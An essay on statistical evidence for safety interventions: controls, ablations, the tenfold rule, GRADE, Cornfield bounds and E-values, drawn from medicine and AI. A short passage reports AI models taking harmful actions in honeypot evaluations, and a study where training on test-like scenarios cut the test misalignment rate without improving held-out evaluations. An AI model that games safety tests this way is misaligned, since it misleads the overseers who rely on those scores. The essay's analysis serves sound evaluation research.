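# Very large effects as evidence that a safety intervention works

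## What controls and ablations establish

A safety intervention is something people do to make a harmful outcome rarer. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug, a hospital changes how its staff insert catheters, a road authority rebuilds a junction, or an AI company retrains a model that behaved badly in tests. To show that the intervention worked, its promoters compare the rate of the harmful outcome with and without it. The two rates are often fairly close, but occasionally they are far apart, such as one in five without the intervention and one in a hundred with it. No threshold for a "very large" effect is agreed on, but a change of roughly fivefold or more in the rate is a workable definition.

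Researchers who see an effect of that size are tempted to skip comparisons they would otherwise insist on. The usual example is the parachute. Nobody randomly assigns jumpers to go with or without one, because the effect is "plainly visible", as *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (Powell, Olivier and Prasad, 2022) puts it. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) applies the same intuition to medicine, with a rule of thumb that a tenfold effect can take the place of a randomised trial. Whether that is wise depends on what the omitted comparison would have established. Researchers most often omit a control or an ablation, and these establish different things.

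The temptation to treat a very large effect as evidence that an intervention works also arises outside medicine. For medical treatments, the outcome is death, disease or recovery in individual patients. Hospital and road programmes change how a whole ward or junction works, and their managers count infections or crashes. Safety training of AI models relies largely on fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples. Developers check the result with a model evaluation, which scores what the model does in a set of tasks or situations. Some of these situations are honeypot scenarios, tests that give the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model takes the harmful action.

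The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one defence against attacks on AI models, a filter that a company may place around its model to detect and block harmful requests or answers. Testers then report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that still make the model do what the defence should prevent.

### The outcome nobody sees

Any statement about what an intervention did compares two outcomes, one of which never happened. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the problem with a patient, Zeus, who receives a new heart on 1 January and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death if he would otherwise have been alive on that day. In the book's notation, Y^(a=1) is his outcome with the treatment and Y^(a=0) is his outcome without it, and the treatment had an effect on him if the two differ. Nobody can observe both, and the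 one that did not happen is called the counterfactual. The counterfactual question is therefore what would have happened without the intervention.

Since effects on individuals are generally out of reach, researchers turn to averages, comparing the rate of an outcome if everybody received the intervention with the rate if nobody did. Even the average can't be read directly from the data. Hernán and Robins imagine Zeus's family of twenty and stipulate whether each member would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die if all twenty had a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero (six relatives are saved and six are killed). In the example, thirteen actually get a transplant and seven of them die (54%), while three of the seven who don't get one die (43%). An observer who saw only these deaths would think the operation harmful. Such a gap would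 be expected if the sicker relatives were the ones who got the transplants.

Sickness would then be a confounder, a third factor linked to receiving the intervention that also affects the outcome. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people without gum disease own more bookshelves, and the association appears year after year in large, representative samples. It arises because richer and better educated people buy more books and also look after their teeth, but collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal that.

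"Artefact" is a broader term for an observed effect produced by something other than the intervention, whether bias, chance or a measurement fault. For computing experiments, Krishnamachari (2026) warns in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* against running every trial of the old method in the morning and every trial of the new one in the afternoon, because the effects of overheating processors or background load can then be mistaken for a difference between the methods.

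### Controls and randomisation

A control is a comparison group or run that differs only in lacking the intervention. It supplies the baseline, the rate of the outcome expected without the intervention. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls the people in a control group "substitutes" for the treated. Their outcomes stand in for the ones the treated would have had without the intervention. This works only if the two groups are exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same rate under the same treatment.

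Randomisation is the most dependable way to get exchangeable groups. Hernán and Robins imagine an investigator on a pavement who wants to know whether looking up at the sky makes other people look up. As each pedestrian approaches, she flips a coin to decide whether to look up or straight ahead. Over a few thousand pedestrians, 55% look up when she does and 1% when she does not. If she had looked up for men and straight ahead for women, a critic could have attributed some of the gap to differences between men and women. Flipping a coin removes that objection, along with similar objections about age, mood, eyesight and anything else nobody recorded.

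Random assignment balances the groups only on average. Bashir and colleagues note that chance differences remain, and that they matter most when the groups are small. Powell and colleagues mention that random assignment also sets when follow-up begins. In a looser comparison, patients may have to survive for some weeks before they can receive a treatment, and those weeks are then wrongly counted as a benefit of the treatment. Random assignment does not correct errors in measuring the outcome, which can bias even a perfectly randomised trial.

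Often the only available control is an earlier period, as when a hospital compares this year's infections with last year's, or a patient's condition after treatment with the condition before. Hernán and Robins give three conditions that must hold for such a comparison within a single subject to measure the effect of the treatment. What the subject received in the earlier period must not affect the later one, the effect must not depend on when it is measured, and the outcome without treatment must be the same in both periods. The last condition causes much of the trouble. A birthmark that has not changed in ten years meets it, but an infection rate that was already falling does not.

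AI models are easier to study than patients in one respect, because developers can copy them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and then on ordinary chat transcripts, with a control run that skipped the stories. When two such runs start from the same model, the model's past can't explain a difference between them, whereas two patients in a clinical trial always have different histories. But training involves chance, so two runs of the same training procedure can also produce different results.

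The choice of control also determines which question a result answers. Glasziou and colleagues describe an operation for heartburn after which the share of patients with abnormal test readings fell from 95% to 5%. They conclude that the operation obviously works. The patients' own earlier readings were enough of a comparison to show this. They add that randomised trials, in which a control group receives the alternative treatment, are needed to find out whether it works better than drugs or other operations.

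### Ratios and differences

Once there are two rates, there are several ways to express the effect. Write p₁ for the rate with the intervention and p₀ for the rate without it. The risk ratio is p₁/p₀. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀, and for a reduction people usually quote it without the minus sign. The odds ratio uses odds in place of rates, where the odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur:

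OR = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Suppose one intervention cuts a harmful outcome from 20% to 1%, and another cuts a rarer one from 1% to 0.05%.

| Measure | From 20% to 1% | From 1% to 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk ratio | 0.05 (twentyfold reduction) | 0.05 (twentyfold reduction) |
| Odds ratio | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Reduction in risk | 19 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| People treated per harm prevented | about 5 | about 105 |

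The bottom row is the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the reduction in risk. The two interventions have the same risk ratio, but the one that acts on the more common harm prevents twenty times as many cases in a population of the same size. Hernán and Robins give the example of a treatment that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, which triples the risk but adds only two cases per million people. Both scales are valid. The ratio is the natural measure of how strongly an intervention acts relative to the baseline, and the arguments for trusting very large effects are based on it, while the difference gives the number of people spared.

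The risk ratio depends on which outcome one counts. A fall in failures from 20% to 1% is a twentyfold reduction, but it is also a rise in successes from 80% to 99%, which gives a risk ratio of only 1.24. Switching outcomes only inverts the odds ratio, from 0.040 to about 25. The risk ratio is also fragile when events are few. With 10,000 cases before the intervention and 10,000 after, a fall from 1% to 0.05% means 100 events against 5. If five more events after the intervention were missed, the true reduction was tenfold, not twentyfold. Missing five events in the fall from 20% to 1%, where the counts are 2,000 and 100, would change the reduction only from twentyfold to nineteenfold.

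### What an ablation adds

Many interventions have several parts. A hospital programme may combine a checklist, new equipment and a training course, and an AI developer may mix several sets of training data. A control lets researchers compare results with and without the whole intervention. To find out what one part contributes, they run an ablation, in which they remove that part, keep the rest and measure again. The word comes from surgery and biology. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought it into the field in the 1970s in work on speech recognition systems, because engineers had built every part of those systems but did not know how much each part mattered.

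Today the word "ablation" covers several practices. Some researchers set the output of chosen neurons or layers in a neural network to zero while it runs. They do this to answer the question "Is this component necessary for the observed behavior?", according to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025). Others remove parts of the method they used to build a system. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, left out single steps of the process that generated their training data. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan ablation studies, also allows an ablation to alter a component instead of deleting it.

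An ablation measures what a component contributes when all the others are present. For example, a bundle of two parts, A and B, might lower a rate from 20% to 1%. If the rate is 10% with A removed, A accounts for a tenfold reduction on top of B. If either part alone would lower the rate to 1%, removing just one changes nothing, so both can look useless. If the parts work only in combination, removing either one returns the rate to 20%, so each appears responsible for the entire twentyfold reduction. Telling these cases apart requires four runs: both parts, A alone, B alone and neither.

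A lesser problem is how researchers choose their ablations. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) observes that researchers often run them to justify a design they have already chosen. They remove the component they want to highlight and show that the score gets worse. A less interesting ingredient that nobody thought to list, such as the amount of extra training, stays in every version, so the ablation doesn't measure its effect.

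### Four claims behind one number

A company reports that new training cut its model's misalignment rate from 20% to 1%. People may use that result to support four claims: that the model's behaviour really changed, that the training changed it, that a particular ingredient of the training changed it, and that the change will hold in real use. The claims need different evidence, and each way a very large effect can mislead undermines one of them.

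Social scientists have a similar scheme. Matthay and Glymour (2020), in *A Graphical Catalog of Threats to Validity*, sort threats to a study by four types of validity. Roughly, statistical conclusion validity concerns whether there is an effect in the data at all, internal validity whether the intervention caused it, construct validity whether the measures and the intervention are labelled correctly, and external validity whether the result extends to other settings. These match the four claims only loosely, since construct validity covers both mislabelled measures, which threaten the first claim, and mislabelled interventions, which threaten the third.

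A very large effect is weaker evidence that behaviour changed than it seems. Krishnamachari points out that the claim that a job-scheduling method cuts average delay by 60%, given without further detail, is consistent with a real improvement, a single lucky run or an unrealistic simulated workload. A control does not always expose a faulty measurement. If an automatic grader looks for certain phrases and training happens to teach the model to avoid them, the grader will work on the control but fail on the trained model. The score can then drop twentyfold even though the model otherwise behaves as before.

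Controls test whether the intervention, rather than something else, caused a real change. A very large effect is some evidence that it did, because a weak confounder cannot produce a twentyfold difference. But the size of the effect doesn't show which parts of the intervention worked. A bundle with one active part can produce the same effect as a bundle with five, and a hospital that copies the wrong part of a successful programme may see no benefit.

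A control and an ablation that both take place inside the same test can't show whether an intervention works in real use. Bashir and colleagues distinguish generalizability, the extent to which an effect found in a study sample applies to the wider population of interest, from transportability, the extent to which it carries over to a different population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for AI models, where results in tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Safety scores can similarly fail to reflect wider behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on scenarios resembling their test, its misalignment rate on the test fell, but there was no matching improvement on held-out evaluations, which are tests unlike anything used to design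 or train the intervention.

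## The rule that a tenfold effect can replace a trial

Doctors adopted some of their best treatments without a randomised trial. In the 1930s they began giving sulphonamides, an early class of antibacterial drug, to women with severe infections after childbirth, and many more survived than doctors expected from past experience. The same drugs had smaller effects in other conditions, where doctors needed controlled trials to tell a moderate benefit from none. Glasziou and colleagues collected sixteen treatments that doctors had accepted on evidence other than trials, including insulin for diabetes, defibrillation and ether as an anaesthetic, and asked when such evidence is convincing.

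They argue that doctors should judge a treatment's effect (the signal) against the expected course of the condition without treatment (the noise). If anyone can predict how an untreated patient will be tomorrow, that prediction can replace a control group.

### Three calculations

A child arrived at a clinic with a plastic bead lodged high in one nostril. The nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead came out. Glasziou and colleagues allow 10 seconds for the kiss to work and suppose that the bead had been stuck for two hours, which is 720 periods of 10 seconds. With treatment there was one removal in one period. Without treatment there were none in 720, and because nobody can divide by zero, they replace the zero with a half:

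rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1440

This "half correction" counts half a spontaneous cure in the two hours. They also put the chance of the bead coming out in the one period when the mother blew at 1 in 720, or about 0.0014, assuming the kiss did nothing and the bead was equally likely to come out in any period.

If nothing happened before treatment, the ratio is twice the waiting time divided by the time the treatment took. For a child brought in after ten minutes, the ratio would be only 120, although the kiss would work just as well. So the figure of 1440 mostly reflects how long the bead had been stuck. To find out how often the kiss works, Glasziou and colleagues looked for case series, which are reports on a run of treated patients with no control group. They found one, in which the kiss worked for 15 of 19 children, and they consider that enough to recommend it without a randomised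 trial.

The second example is laser treatment of a portwine stain, a birthmark that is stable after childhood. The effect of one treatment takes about three months to appear. If a stain has stayed the same for ten years (120 months) and improves three months after treatment, the monthly rates give

rate ratio = (1/3) / (0.5/120) = 80

Glasziou and colleagues call this "relatively convincing". To settle doubts about whether the stain really changed, they suggest photographing it every three months and asking examiners who don't know the dates to pick out the picture taken after treatment. However, the probability is less impressive than the ratio. Ten years contain 40 three-month periods, so by the reasoning used for the bead, the chance of an improvement falling in the right one is about 1 in 40, or 0.025. A single patient would therefore fail the significance test they go on to propose,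 and passing it would take at least two patients with the same history.

Their third example is fundoplication, the heartburn operation mentioned earlier, in which surgeons wrap the top of the stomach around the gullet to stop acid rising. They compare shares of patients here instead of rates over time. The share with abnormal readings fell from 95% to 5%, a ratio of about 20. The exact patient numbers give 22, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 9.8 to 49. In later follow-up studies, the share of patients with reflux symptoms fell from 100% to around 5%, but the use of antacids fell only fivefold. Whether the operation meets a tenfold threshold therefore depends on which outcome the researchers count.

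### Why speed and stability matter as much as size

Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how predictable they are without treatment. The table gives their order and examples, with a note on what an observer could predict in each case.

| Course without treatment | Examples | What an observer can predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Portwine stain, lodged object | No change |
| Progressive | Cataract, many cancers | The patient gets worse |
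| Spontaneously remitting | Colds, viral rashes | The patient recovers, but the day is uncertain |
| Fluctuating | Eczema, depression, rheumatoid arthritis | Good and bad spells |
| Episodic | Migraine, asthma | Further attacks at irregular times |
| Probabilistic | Stroke | Only a risk that the event will happen |

The formula for the ratio assumes that the past rate of recovery is a good guide to the future rate, which isn't true of colds because they end after about a week. Suppose someone has been ill for five days, takes a useless remedy and is well a day later. The ratio is (1/1)/(0.5/5) = 10. Three patients with that history would also bring the probability below 0.01, since (1/5)³ = 0.008, so the remedy would pass both tests.

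Glasziou and colleagues say that confidence is greatest when the ratio is large and the change is rapid compared with the natural course of the condition. A rapid change leaves less time for anything else to intervene. Hearing aids improve hearing at once, so researchers don't need a trial to show this benefit. Their effect on social life and quality of life is slower and less predictable, and randomised trials are the most reliable way to detect it.

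Most safety outcomes belong in the bottom row of the table. A driver who gets safely through a rebuilt junction would almost certainly have got safely through the old one. Infections, crashes and harmful actions by an AI model usually don't happen, so the evidence has to be a change in their rate across many cases. Glasziou and colleagues are most confident about mechanical interventions such as surgical procedures, where a patient with a stable condition responds quickly.

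### The rule and its grounds

Glasziou and colleagues say that how large is large enough will always be a matter of judgment, but they offer a rule of thumb, comparable to the convention of accepting p = 0.05 as significant. It has two parts:

- The probability that the treated and untreated observations come from the same population, calculated in the conventional way, should be below 0.01.
- The rate ratio should be large. Ratios beyond 10, they suggest, are "highly likely to reflect real treatment effects".

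The first part of the rule deals with chance and the second with bias. For the second, Glasziou and colleagues cite simulations in which a confounder could explain a relative rate beyond 5 to 10 only if it had implausibly strong links with both the treatment and the outcome. This argument goes back to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking in the 1950s. They also cite a study that compared randomly selected control groups from trials run at several centres. Differences between these groups can't come from the treatment, since no control patient received it. The study found that modest confounding was very likely but that confounding that extreme was unlikely. Glasziou and colleagues add that more work on other datasets is "clearly desirable".

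A ratio that passes the rule is evidence that the treatment works, but Glasziou and colleagues accept that confounding may have inflated the ratio. For example, a study that exaggerates a fourfold effect by a factor of 2.5 will show a tenfold effect. The rule would correctly identify the treatment as effective, but the published figure would be far too high.

The best-known failures of non-randomised evidence involved effects below the tenfold threshold. *Where are randomized trials necessary* (Powell and Prasad, 2022) describes one of them, hormone therapy after the menopause. A large cohort study of American nurses suggested that it protected women from heart disease, and doctors prescribed it across the country until a randomised trial found more cardiovascular disease with hormones than with placebo. Glasziou and colleagues point out that the relative risks behind hormone therapy, and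 behind a similar episode with beta carotene, were only around 2 (or 0.5, depending on the direction of the comparison). This is a fair defence of the threshold, but two failures below 10 can't show how often results above 10 are wrong.

They also checked their three examples against the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's guidelines for judging causation. All three treatments came before their effects, had very strong effects and were plausible given what doctors know of the conditions. The treatments did worse on the remaining guidelines. Only the laser showed a dose-response relation, in which more treatment produces more effect, and evidence for the mother's kiss wasn't consistent across settings and methods. The case for these treatments therefore depends heavily on the size of the effect and on a widely understood mechanism.

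Glasziou and colleagues concede that the ratio for the bead is probably an overestimate, because doctors are more likely to notice and report a success than a failure. They also accept that comparing rival treatments takes a randomised trial, for the bead as for the heartburn operation. Powell and colleagues describe how cancer researchers ran such trials for the leukaemia drug imatinib. Blood counts had returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients in an early trial, but researchers still tested the drug against the standard drugs in large randomised trials. For dostarlimab, a more recent cancer drug, Powell and colleagues propose a trial that would add a standard-treatment group only if too many patients relapsed.

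### The lower thresholds in GRADE

Many medical guideline panels rate their evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which classes certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a large effect can raise the rating. Reviewers consider moving up one level for a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for a ratio above 5 or below 0.2. Moving up two levels gives a non-randomised study the same rating as a good trial. The justification is again that few confounders are strong enough to produce such ratios.

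GRADE's threshold is lower, at fivefold rather than tenfold, but reviewers consider an upgrade only if they haven't already marked the studies down for other faults. Case series almost always lose a level, because they have no untreated patients followed over the same period. All three of the 2007 examples rest on evidence of that kind, so under GRADE they would usually end up at very low certainty, however large the ratio. Guyatt and colleagues leave room for exceptions. They say a rapid response to treatment, or a steady decline without it, strengthens the case for an upgrade. They also list treatments, such as dialysis for terminal kidney failure and adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, that were so successful in patients who had almost always done badly that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile.

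The GRADE handbook cautions that reviewers should rarely upgrade when the confidence interval extends well below the threshold, and that they should be careful with subjective outcomes, especially if the assessors knew who had received the treatment. Reviewers should also convert odds ratios to risk ratios before judging the size of an effect. If a recovery rate rises from 40% to 80%, for instance, the odds ratio is 6 but the risk ratio is only 2, so without the conversion a borderline effect would look very large.

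Infant sleeping position shows that an important safety effect can fall well short of either rule's top threshold. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review in which the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs (interval 2.98 to 6.68), which is enough to raise the evidence rating by one level. According to the handbook, sudden infant deaths fell by 50–70% in numerous countries after campaigns urged parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, a twofold to threefold reduction.

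### How many treatments are parachutes?

The parachute example comes from a satirical paper, Smith and Pell's *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003), which reported a systematic review of randomised trials of parachutes and found none. The paper noted that people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without a parachute. It also suggested that people who jump without one probably have more psychiatric illness, so the apparent benefit might only reflect who chooses to wear one. It said readers could either accept that common sense has a place "under exceptional circumstances" or volunteer for a placebo-controlled trial.

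Parachutes easily pass the tenfold rule. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, put the death rate at nearly 100% without one and 1.1 per 100,000 jumps with one, a ratio of about 90,000. A fall also kills in only one way, whereas most diseases have several causes and a treatment may act on only one of them. To see whether doctors were using the comparison well, Hayes and colleagues checked 822 articles that cited the satirical parachute paper and found 35 that compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. They then searched for randomised trials of those practices. Xu and Prasad (2022), in *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, did the same for articles published from 2016 to 2020.

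| | Hayes and colleagues | Xu and Prasad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practices likened to a parachute | 35 | 21 |
| With a randomised trial | 22 | 14 |
| Trials supported the practice | 6 | 5 |
| Trials refuted the claim | 5 | 7 |
| Mixed results | 5 | 2 |
| Trials halted or still without results | 6 | 0 |

Trials supported 11 of the 30 comparisons that had trial results and refuted 12. Three of the refutations concern the same practice, placing stents in narrowed kidney arteries. Some doctors went on defending it by comparing it to a parachute after a large trial had found no benefit.

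Hayes and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that practices likened to parachutes are no more likely to work than the average treatment tested in a trial, which succeeds a little over half the time. They reach a success rate of 50% by counting mixed results as successes and including the six trials without results in the total. Among the 16 practices with results, the rate is 38% if mixed results count as failures and 69% if they count as successes. The sample is also skewed towards disputed practices, because those are the ones doctors write articles to defend. The success rate also leaves out the 13 practices without trials, which include mechanical ventilation for injured lungs and surgery for bleeding between the skull and the brain. These two are among the practices on the list most likely to deserve the comparison with parachutes.

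Hayes and colleagues could calculate a benefit for five of the six successful practices. In four of them, the rate of the outcome changed by a factor of about two. The fifth, in vitro fertilisation, raised the live birth rate from 1% to 29%. So doctors were calling treatments parachutes when the effects were about as large as the misleading ones for hormone therapy and beta carotene. Those four practices would have failed the tenfold rule, so they aren't evidence against it. But they do show that a doctor's feeling that a benefit is obvious can't replace calculating its size.

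When everyone believes in a treatment, doctors may allow only patients with little to gain into a trial, which can then miss a real benefit. Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in a sequel to the original joke, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They randomly gave 23 volunteers a parachute or an empty backpack, and nobody was hurt in either group because the aircraft were parked and the average jump was 0.6 metres. Powell and Prasad reply that this is a fault in how people run trials rather than an argument against randomising, and that almost any medical treatment can go into a trial. Their example is appendicitis. Many people predicted that nobody would ever randomise patients between surgery and antibiotics, but researchers have since done so at least four times. Powell and Prasad would keep the 2007 rule for use alongside trials.

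### What the rule takes for granted

The tenfold rule assumes that the baseline is known. A bead that has not moved for two hours will probably not move in the next ten seconds. Guyatt and colleagues give an example with an equally secure baseline. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 1.64 per 1,000 were admitted to hospital with bleeding within 30 days and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. These events hardly ever happen in a given month to people who have not had the procedure, so the study provides high-certainty evidence of harm without a control group. A hospital's infection rate or a junction's crash rate is not a secure baseline in this way, because it can rise or fall from year to year whatever the managers do.

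The rule also assumes that the outcome was measured accurately. Neither of its parts tests for a faulty instrument, and collecting more data with the same instrument lowers the p-value without correcting the error. It is harder to judge whether a birthmark has faded than whether a bead is out, which is why Glasziou and colleagues suggested the undated photographs.

Finally, the measured outcome has to be the one people care about. The mother's kiss meets this condition because its purpose is to get the bead out. One of the parachute claims that Hayes and colleagues examined was that diabetes drugs that lower blood sugar will invariably protect the heart too, but large trials refuted it. AI developers face the same problem. With enough test scenarios, a fall in the misalignment rate from 20% to 1% would easily pass both parts of the rule, but it concerns only the model's behaviour in tests.

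## How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The tenfold rule depends on the claim that few confounders are strong enough to imitate a very large effect. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors expressed that claim mathematically in 1959, during the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so the human evidence came from comparing people who had chosen to smoke with people who had not. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might lead some people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, which would produce the association even if cigarettes were harmless.

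*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) recounts that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about sixty times. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues argued in *Smoking and lung cancer* that an excess of that size was too great to come from an indirect association.

### Cornfield's inequality

Suppose that cigarettes do nothing, and that smokers get more lung cancer only because more of them have a hidden factor, X. Let q₁ be the share of smokers who have X and q₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. People with X have b times the cancer risk of people without it. Averaging over people with and without X in each group, the risk ratio that an investigator observes is

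RR = [1 + (b − 1)q₁] / [1 + (b − 1)q₀]

The ratio a = q₁/q₀ is how many times more common X is among smokers. The top line is then 1 + a(b − 1)q₀. Multiplying the bottom line by a gives a + a(b − 1)q₀, which is at least as large as the top line, so RR can't exceed a. It can't exceed b either, because RR is largest when every smoker has X and no non-smoker does, and then the top line is b and the bottom line is 1. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, notes that Cornfield proved only the first of these limits, although both now carry his name. Schlesselman proved the second in 1978.

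To explain a ninefold risk, X would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and sixty times as common among heavy smokers. Cornfield and his co-authors argued that nobody had suggested a candidate and that the odds of finding one seemed very small. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that the genetic and hormonal candidates proposed were all far too weakly linked to smoking.

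Díaz and colleagues describe the requirement as a ninefold increase in the probability of smoking, but *a* is the ratio of the hidden cause's prevalence among smokers to its prevalence among non-smokers. If 90% of people smoked, a rare gene that raised its carriers' probability of smoking to 99% would increase it by only a tenth, yet the gene would be about eleven times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. So when nearly everyone receives an intervention, a factor with little influence on who receives it can still have a large *a*.

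The size of the effect was only part of the case against Fisher. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that scientists rejected his hypothesis in the 1950s because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, and a population's inherited constitution doesn't change that fast. Cornfield and his co-authors also cited animal experiments, the agreement between different kinds of study, and the higher risk among heavier smokers.

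### The bounding factor

Cornfield's limits treat the two links separately, although a confounder needs both at once. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined them. For the simple factor X, the result follows from the formula above. Replacing q₀ with q₁/a gives

RR = [1 + (b − 1)q₁] / [1 + (b − 1)q₁/a]

This grows as q₁ grows, so it is largest when q₁ = 1. Its value there is the bounding factor:

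B = (a × b)/(a + b − 1)

B is the largest risk ratio that a confounder of that strength can produce when the intervention has no effect. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the limit also holds for a confounder with many levels, for several confounders taken together, and for a confounder that acts more strongly in one group than in the other. Dividing the observed ratio by B gives the smallest true effect consistent with such confounding. For a protective intervention, researchers first invert the ratio, so that 0.05 becomes 20. They also reverse the comparison in a, so that it measures how many times more common the harmful factor is among the untreated than among the treated.

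B is always smaller than both a and b when these are above 1. Two links of strength 2 can produce a ratio of at most 1.33, two links of 5 at most 2.78, and two links of 10 at most 5.26. In one large early study, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers (95% interval 8.02 to 14.36). A confounder with both links at 10.73 would just meet Cornfield's conditions, but B would be 5.63, so smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91.

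### The E-value

Since two numbers are awkward to report, VanderWeele and Ding later proposed a single one, the E-value. It is the strength that a confounder needs if its links with the intervention and the outcome are equally strong. Setting a = b = E and B = RR gives

E²/(2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

The quadratic's second root is below 1, so it doesn't describe a confounder that could produce the effect. The last column of the table gives the required b in the extreme case where every treated unit has the confounder and no untreated unit does.

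| Observed risk ratio (inverted for a reduction) | E-value | Required b in the extreme case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 39.5 | 20 |

If one link is weaker than the E-value, the other has to be stronger. For the smoking study, the E-value is 20.95, or 15.52 when calculated from the lower end of the confidence interval. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) recommends routinely reporting both figures.

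The E-value formula is for risk ratios, and using an odds ratio instead can inflate the result. When the outcome affects 15% of people or more, Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, advise taking the square root of the odds ratio first. In the earlier example, where the recovery rate rises from 40% to 80%, the odds ratio is 6. Putting 6 straight into the formula gives an E-value of 11.5, and taking the square root first gives 4.3. The risk ratio of 2 gives the correct E-value, 3.4.

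The choice between counting failures and counting successes matters even more, as it does for the risk ratio. If failures fall from 20% to 1%, the E-value is 39.5 for failures but only 1.8 for successes. Both figures are correct, because a factor that multiplies the risk of failure many times may barely change the chance of success.

### Vaccines and healthier recipients

*The impossible confounder* (Costa, 2025) applies this reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines. Some critics had argued that vaccinated people did better only because they differed from the unvaccinated in health or behaviour. Costa randomly generated 30,000 hypothetical confounders, which were up to ten times as common among vaccinated people and reduced the risk of disease by 0% to 99%. He reports that only 1.4% of them could explain a risk ratio of 0.08 for symptomatic infection, which some early studies of the Pfizer-BioNTech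 vaccine had found, and 5.8% could explain a ratio of 0.25, which is typical of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

These percentages are unreliable. Costa multiplied the two links together and counted a confounder as sufficient if the product was 0.08 or less. Under that test, a confounder ten times as common among the vaccinated must cut the risk of disease to 0.8% of what it would otherwise be, while one 1.1 times as common must cut it only to 7.3%. The test is backwards, because a protective factor distorts the comparison more when it is more unevenly distributed. His stated ranges and test also imply about 20% and 45%, rather than 1.4% and 5.8%.

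The bounding factor gives a sounder answer. For a risk ratio of 0.08, the inverse is 12.5 and the E-value is about 24.5. By Cornfield's second limit, a hidden factor would also have to cut the risk of disease by at least 92%, however unevenly it was spread. But many of Costa's hypothetical confounders are strong enough to explain that ratio. Because lacking the protective factor is the harmful condition, the ratio a compares how common that lack is among unvaccinated and vaccinated people. Costa capped the ratio for having the factor at ten, but this doesn't cap the ratio for lacking it. If every vaccinated person and one in ten unvaccinated people had a factor that cut the risk by 99%, a useless vaccine would appear to have a risk ratio of about 0.01. When every vaccinated person has the factor, about a third of the draws from his ranges could explain a ratio of 0.08, and well over half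 could explain 0.25. His simulation therefore doesn't show that confounding is an unlikely explanation. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes a more formal version of his approach, which replaces the threshold with the probability that confounding exceeds it. That probability would also depend on what researchers assume about likely confounders.

Real examples of confounding are more useful than imaginary draws. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* (Lyth, Spreco and colleagues, 2026) studied 245,696 people aged 65 or over in south-east Sweden, 68% of whom received the updated vaccine in the 2024–25 season. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, immune status and country of birth, the vaccine appeared to prevent 75% of hospital admissions for COVID-19. But people who received it also had 0.43 times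 the death rate from all causes of people who did not.

Lyth and colleagues used all-cause death as a negative control outcome, one that the intervention should hardly affect. COVID-19 could not explain most of the gap in deaths, since there were 4,822 deaths but only 519 admissions for the disease, and leaving out the people admitted hardly changed the ratio. The researchers attribute the gap to frail people being less likely to get the vaccine. Among people who had also had the previous year's vaccine, the ratio was 0.27, a 3.7-fold difference. If confounding that remained after the adjustments produced all of that difference, at least one of the confounder's links, to vaccination or to death, had a strength of about 6.9. Without such data, many researchers would probably have called a confounder that strong implausible.

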